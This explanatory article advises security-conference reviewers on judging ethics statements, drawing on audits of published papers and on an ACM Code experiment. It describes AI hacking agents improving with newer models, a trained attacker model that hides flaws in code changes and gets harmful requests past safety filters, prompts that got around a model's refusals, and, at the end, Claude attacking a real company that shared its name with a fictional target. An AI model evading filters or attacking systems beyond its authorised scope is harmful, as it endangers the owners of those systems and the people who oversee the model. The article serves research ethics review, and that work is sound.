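The drone team's reasoning can help a reviewer only if the team includes it in the paper, and most security papers don't discuss ethics. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, read all 1,154 papers that the four leading security conferences published in 2024. They found no discussion of ethics in 839 (73%). Of the rest, 270 had a titled ethics section and 45 discussed ethics elsewhere.

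### How authors write about ethics now

Many of the 839 papers that didn't discuss ethics had little to discuss. Most of them offered proofs, better system designs or ways to detect vulnerabilities, and reported neither a specific vulnerability nor research on people, so 73% isn't a failure rate. Ethics discussions were much more common in papers that involved human subjects (102 of 116, or 88%) than in the rest (213 of 1,038, or 21%). A paper on a simulation-only attack would normally belong to the second group.

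| What the paper mentioned | Papers (of 1,154) |
|---|---|
| Disclosing vulnerabilities | 257 |
| Balancing or reducing harms | 159 |
| Confidentiality | 110 |
| Informed consent | 89 |
| Paying participants | 79 |
| Obeying laws | 56 |
| The Menlo Report, by name | 36 |
| Fairness and equity | 18 |
| Protecting vulnerable people | 11 |

The figure of 159 for harms is an overcount, because it includes papers that only stated that the research hurt nobody. The main results give no separate count for misuse or for papers that cite the ACM Code. A few papers said that they followed ethical guidelines without naming any, so a search for the Code's name could miss some authors who had it in mind.

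The counts are probably reliable enough for broad comparisons. Two people coded the first 460 papers and discussed their disagreements. One person coded each of the remaining papers, and the lead author rechecked a random tenth of the total. All the papers appeared before USENIX Security began requiring ethics sections in 2025, so the share with a section has probably risen since.

Sri Ramulu and colleagues also interviewed 24 researchers, from doctoral students to professors, for an average of 48 minutes each. Some had served on program or ethics committees. The interviews suggest that authors think about ethics more than their papers reveal. Several described dropping projects because they could find no ethical way to do them, and a count of published papers misses those decisions. But everyone interviewed had agreed to talk about ethics, so they probably care about it more than the average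 author does.

Many of the researchers relied on instinct or on what an adviser had taught them when thinking about ethics, and most had no formal training in it. One researcher, whose work involves neither human subjects nor attacks on systems, said that ethics came up mainly in evaluating and presenting results. An author in that position may not think about misuse until the paper is nearly finished, when it is late to choose a different target or warn a manufacturer.

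Reviewers rely mostly on the authors' account. One interviewee thought reviewers could not determine whether research was ethical, only whether the authors "address the ethics issues in their write-up". Another had rejected papers that explained the ethical details badly. Reviewers may therefore reject careful research because its ethics statement is vague, or accept careless research because its statement is well written. Specific claims help with both problems because reviewers can compare them with the rest of the paper.

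### The parts of a sound statement

Happe and Cito end their audit of attack-agent papers with a checklist for future authors. They derived it from the 2026 conference rules, and most of it applies to any technique that can be used for attacks. The first item is a titled section, so that reviewers can find the statement. The table below lists the remaining items in order and adds one on release, which Happe and Cito want conferences to ask about explicitly. The example in the table is an invented AI agent that breaks into web servers, and all the figures are fictional.

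| Part | Weak sentence | Sentence a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders | "This work benefits the security community." | "Web hosts can use our results to decide what to patch first. Small businesses that rarely install updates would suffer most from misuse." |
| Harms against benefits | "The benefits outweigh the risks." | "We published the method because hosts can block it by changing one default setting. If they had needed new software, we would have waited for it." |
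| Mitigations | "We ran all experiments in a secure sandbox." | "The agent could reach only our 40 test servers. Before each run, we confirmed that connections to other addresses failed. This does not limit what other people do with the agent." |
| Misuse | "Like any security tool, the agent is dual-use." | "By changing one line, someone could aim the agent at a real company. It broke into 12 of our 40 servers without human help." |
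| Better AI models | "Future models will make the agent more effective." | "With a model released six months later, the agent broke into 21 servers. We will repeat this test before we release any code." |
| Ethics review | "IRB approval was not required." | "Our IRB replied that the study had no human subjects. It did not assess misuse, so we asked two colleagues outside the project to do so." |
| Disclosure | "We followed responsible disclosure practices." | "We found no new vulnerabilities. Our prompts got around the AI model's refusals, so we sent them to its provider on March 3." |
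| Release | "We will release the code responsibly." | "Anyone can download the scoring program and results. We give the agent only to web hosts that agree not to share it." |
| Advice for defenders | "Organizations should keep their systems up to date." | "Limiting each account to five login attempts an hour stopped the agent on 9 of the 12 servers." |

Some sentences in the last column make the study look riskier than the weak versions do. Reviewers shouldn't penalize authors for this, because a vague statement about the same agent would hide the risk.

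Happe and Cito ask for more ethics review than the conferences do. They would involve an ethics board whenever an agent reaches its target over the public internet, and whenever a study targets other people's systems, even if the owners have agreed.

The item on better AI models is their addition, and they could not derive it from any conference rule. *Baselines Before Architecture* shows how much a stronger model can improve the same tool. The general-purpose coding agent Codex solved an average of 67% of 104 hacking exercises with OpenAI's GPT-5, 80% with GPT-5.2 and 92% with GPT-5.5. The researchers changed only the model and the spending limit, and GPT-5.5 still solved 89 exercises (86%) within GPT-5's limit of 75 cents per exercise.

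Authors can't test future models, and predictions about them may be little more than guesses, but they can compare an older model with a newer one and say which parts of their risk assessment depend on the weakness of current models. For example, a low success rate may not last, but a better model may change very little if the attacker needs physical access to the target. The item also matters when authors withhold code for an attack that doesn't use AI, because AI tools are getting better at rebuilding programs from papers.

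### Four statements from 2026

Four recent papers show how authors handle these parts in practice. An omission is a fault in the statement and not evidence of misconduct.

The ethics section of *Baselines Before Architecture* has one paragraph each on dual-use, the experiment and disclosure. It lists what the team released and states that no "production systems, third-party infrastructure, or live services were tested". The limitations section acknowledges that the released data can't show every network address the agents tried to contact. Both statements can be true, since an agent can contact an outside address without attacking it. But after the containment failures of 2026, a reviewer would want both in the ethics section.

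The section describes the promised logs of a few runs as "redacted", while an appendix calls them "flag-redacted". Removing the flag, the hidden text an agent has to find, keeps the answer secret but may leave the steps of the attack fully visible.

The same section doesn't mention the effect of better models, although this is one of the paper's main results. It doesn't identify who might be hurt by misuse or give defenders any advice. It also omits a good argument for publishing the paper's prompts, which is that they would be of little use to an attacker. Codex solved 70 exercises in each of two attempts with its default instructions, but between 58 and 68 with the two prompts written for security work.

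A statement can also describe what an attack tool is for without explaining what it can do. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained two groups of AI models against each other. The attackers, called Red, insert a known type of weakness into working software, and the defenders, called Blue, try to find it. The ethics statement specifies that all attacks ran in temporary containers without network access, on the team's own copies of the applications. It adds that Red exists only to train Blue and doesn't search for unknown weaknesses.

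These limits are real, but Red learned to hide a weakness in a code change that works as intended and passes its tests. Someone trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project would need the same skill. The researchers in the hypocrite commits study wrote such changes by hand, and a trained model could produce many more. The statement doesn't say who, if anyone, will be able to obtain Red.

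In a second experiment, Red rewrote harmful requests to get them past filters that protect AI models. According to the ethics statement, the paper introduces no technique for this beyond those in its public source data. However, training raised Red's success rate against WildGuard, a publicly available filter, from 12.4% to 27.8%. This is consistent with the statement, because a model can get better at using known techniques. Pahwa and colleagues could have included the increase next to the claim, along with their finding that the same requests had a 9.3% success rate against their own filter.

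An ethics statement sometimes leaves out relevant facts that appear elsewhere in the paper. *AutoSUT* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) examines whether public records of real attacks contain enough detail to rebuild the computers the attackers targeted. Its ethics statement names a specific misuse, treating the measurements as ready-made recipes for repeating an attack. The statement would be stronger if it cited the paper's own figures, which are good evidence that this would be difficult. Across 20 reconstructed environments, the public records supported only 24.5% of the details, and analysts had to supply 59% themselves.

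According to the ethics statement, the main part of the study neither created exploits nor carried out live intrusions, and an optional part on virtual machines ran only attacks from the public records. The statement omits another set of tests, described earlier in the paper, in which the team ran a known 2021 exploit against the Apache web server, guessed passwords, and moved from one machine to another. These tests ran in containers on a network with no route to the host computer or the internet. The risk was small and the containment was good, but someone who read only the ethics statement wouldn't know that the tests had taken place.

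Happe and Cito's own statement is short, which suits a review of published papers. They say that the study involved no human subjects, live systems or new attack capability, and that marking information as missing identifies a gap in reporting and is not an accusation. By their own checklist, the statement should also identify stakeholders. These include the researchers who wrote the 54 papers, because an appendix lists each paper's result by name. Sri Ramulu and colleagues faced a similar choice and decided not to share all their data, so that nobody could use it to shame other researchers. Either decision is defensible, since printing the results lets readers check the audit, but Happe and Cito could have explained theirs in a sentence.

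### A model statement for the drone study

Suppose that two years have passed since the drone team warned the manufacturers. One has updated its drones and the other has not, and the team is publishing on the date it announced. With some further fictional details, its statement might read:

> We attacked a copy of a navigation component that two manufacturers use in delivery drones. The simulator had no network connection and controlled no real drone. Our success rates may be too high because the simulator leaves out safety checks that some drones make before landing (ACM Code 2018, principle 1.3). Criminals could use the attack to steal parcels, injure people under a route or interrupt deliveries of medicine. To reduce this harm (1.2), we warned both manufacturers and the aviation regulator two years ago and told them when we would publish. One manufacturer has updated its drones. The other's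 drones remain vulnerable, and it has given no date for a repair. We are publishing because hospitals need to know about the weakness to arrange backup deliveries (1.1), and because we expected a deadline to make repairs more likely. We give the attack code only to the manufacturers, the regulator and approved researchers, but AI tools may let others rebuild it from the paper, so this will only delay misuse. Operators can restrict landings to marked pads, which stopped 46 of 50 simulated attacks. We are not experts in aviation safety, so an independent engineer checked our estimate of the injury risk (2.6).

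Each citation of the Code identifies the duty behind a particular claim. For example, the team cites the honesty principle, 1.3, where it admits a limitation that weakens its result. To judge whether the team met those duties, a reviewer can use the facts beside the citations, such as the two-year warning and the missing safety checks, since the citations alone don't prove it.

The claim about the deadline is the hardest to check, and a reviewer could ask how the manufacturers responded when they heard about it. The advice on landing pads also comes from the simulator, so it has the same limitations as the attack results. The team left out its estimate of future incidents because small changes in the assumptions would reverse the answer, but it could put the calculation in an appendix. The 2026 USENIX rules would also have required a fuller stakeholder analysis.

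### Questions for reviewers

If the whole defense is "we follow the ACM Code", a reviewer can ask the authors:

- Which principles applied to this study, and did any of them conflict?
- What did you change, withhold or abandon because of them?
- How did you apply them to publication, as well as to the experiment?

The most useful question for a reviewer is what the authors changed because of the Code. They may have changed nothing, which is fine for a low-risk study, but then citing the Code does not strengthen the study's defense.

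"All experiments were simulated" calls for more technical questions:

- Which parts of the target were simulated, and which were real software or equipment?
- What could the attack have reached outside the test environment, and how did you check?
- What would someone have to change to use the attack on a real target?
- What will you release, and have you told the people who could make the attack harder?

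Authors can usually answer each question in a sentence or two during the rebuttal. Reviewers should ask even when they think they know the answer, because their assumptions can be wrong. One researcher told Sri Ramulu and colleagues about a reviewer who objected to a study because the reviewer assumed that students share rooms, which they don't at the researcher's university.

Some statements read as if the authors wrote them only to satisfy a rule. The clearest sign is text that would fit any other paper on the same subject. A reviewer should also be suspicious if every sentence is about the laboratory, if an IRB exemption takes the place of an argument, or if the authors promise to do something later that they should have done before submitting, such as reporting a flaw.

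None of these signs proves that the authors were careless. Two sentences may be enough for a low-risk paper, and one interviewee worried that requiring an ethics section from everyone would lead to "boilerplate". A missing IRB approval is also weak evidence, because some researchers have no board to ask. In nine papers from the 2024 sample, researchers reported that they had wanted a review but couldn't get one. Polished writing doesn't show that the authors were careful, since a language model can produce it in seconds. A reviewer will learn more by picking two factual claims and checking them against the methods section.

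A vague sentence or a missing heading is normally a matter for the rebuttal. A reviewer should refer the paper to the research ethics committee, or to the chairs if the conference has no committee, in more serious cases:

- The experiment affected people or systems without permission, or containment failed.
- The paper describes a flaw that the authors haven't reported to anyone who could fix it.
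- The authors plan to release a tool that works on real targets, and defenders have no good response.
- The reviewers disagree about whether publication is acceptable, or none of them knows enough about the affected system.

The referral should include a specific question, such as whether hospitals still use the version of an infusion pump that the authors attacked. Most interviewees who had worked with ethics committees found them helpful, but one pointed out that members don't always know the subject of the papers they receive.

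A committee can often do more about a simulation-only study than about an experiment that has already hurt someone. Rejecting the paper doesn't undo the injury, and the interviewees disagreed about what to do with such work. Some favored immediate rejection, while others wanted to publish it so that people could learn from the mistake. They agreed more widely that a paper should not be published if publication itself would cause the harm. Most of the possible harm from a simulated attack is still in the future, so the committee can reduce it by asking the authors to warn a manufacturer or restrict their code before publication. Rejection alone may achieve less, because the authors can post the paper online or submit it elsewhere.

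### Whether reading the Code changes decisions

Experimental evidence gives reviewers another reason to ask what authors did differently because of the Code. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the Code changed the ethical decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and found no significant effect.

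The participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on the ACM Code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. For each of 11 situations, mostly based on questions programmers had posted online, everyone then chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one, a developer could either copy data to a personal drive to continue working at home or stay late at the office. Another resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software detected emissions tests and reduced a car's pollution only during the tests.

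The Code group consisted of 29 students and 49 professionals, and the control group of 34 students and 56 professionals. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any of the 11 situations in either the student or the professional sample. McNamara and colleagues got the same result when they excluded two students who had barely looked at the background material.

The study is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one. On a situation about the responsibility to report a problem, the Code group chose one of the two actions about 12 percentage points more often than the control group in both samples, but chance could easily produce a difference of this size in such small groups. A standard calculation suggests that the professional sample was large enough to reliably detect only differences of about 27 points or more on a single situation, even before correcting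 for multiple tests. Some situations also left little room for improvement. In the one about copying data, 32 of the 34 control-group students already chose to stay at the office.

The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics. The experiment therefore compared the Code with a general appeal to ethical standards, and the Code might have had a larger effect compared with no reminder. The choices were hypothetical, and the short descriptions left out details that a developer would know in a real job. The result may not apply to researchers who spend months on an attack and then defend it to reviewers.

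Other research is mixed. McNamara and colleagues adapted their design from a study of business students, which had also found no significant effect from a code of ethics. But they also cited six studies in other fields in which people with a code made fewer unethical choices. In 2025, Sri Ramulu and colleagues still relied on the 2018 experiment, citing no replication, when they claimed that the ACM and IEEE codes do not significantly influence professionals' decisions. The experiment had tested only the ACM code.

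Real examples may work better than principles. After the questionnaire, 19 of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them had been willing to write the cheating software. Students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing. It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that summarizes software engineering research, pointed out that this sample was very small. The researchers also didn't randomize who knew the story, and students who follow such news may be more cautious anyway.

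In his university's announcement of the study (NC State, 2018), Murphy-Hill still called it admirable for ACM to keep its code up to date, but asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behavior. A professor who supervises attack research could have students read principle 1.2 before they choose a target, alongside an account of how Claude attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional target. The students could then write down what they would check in their own experiment.
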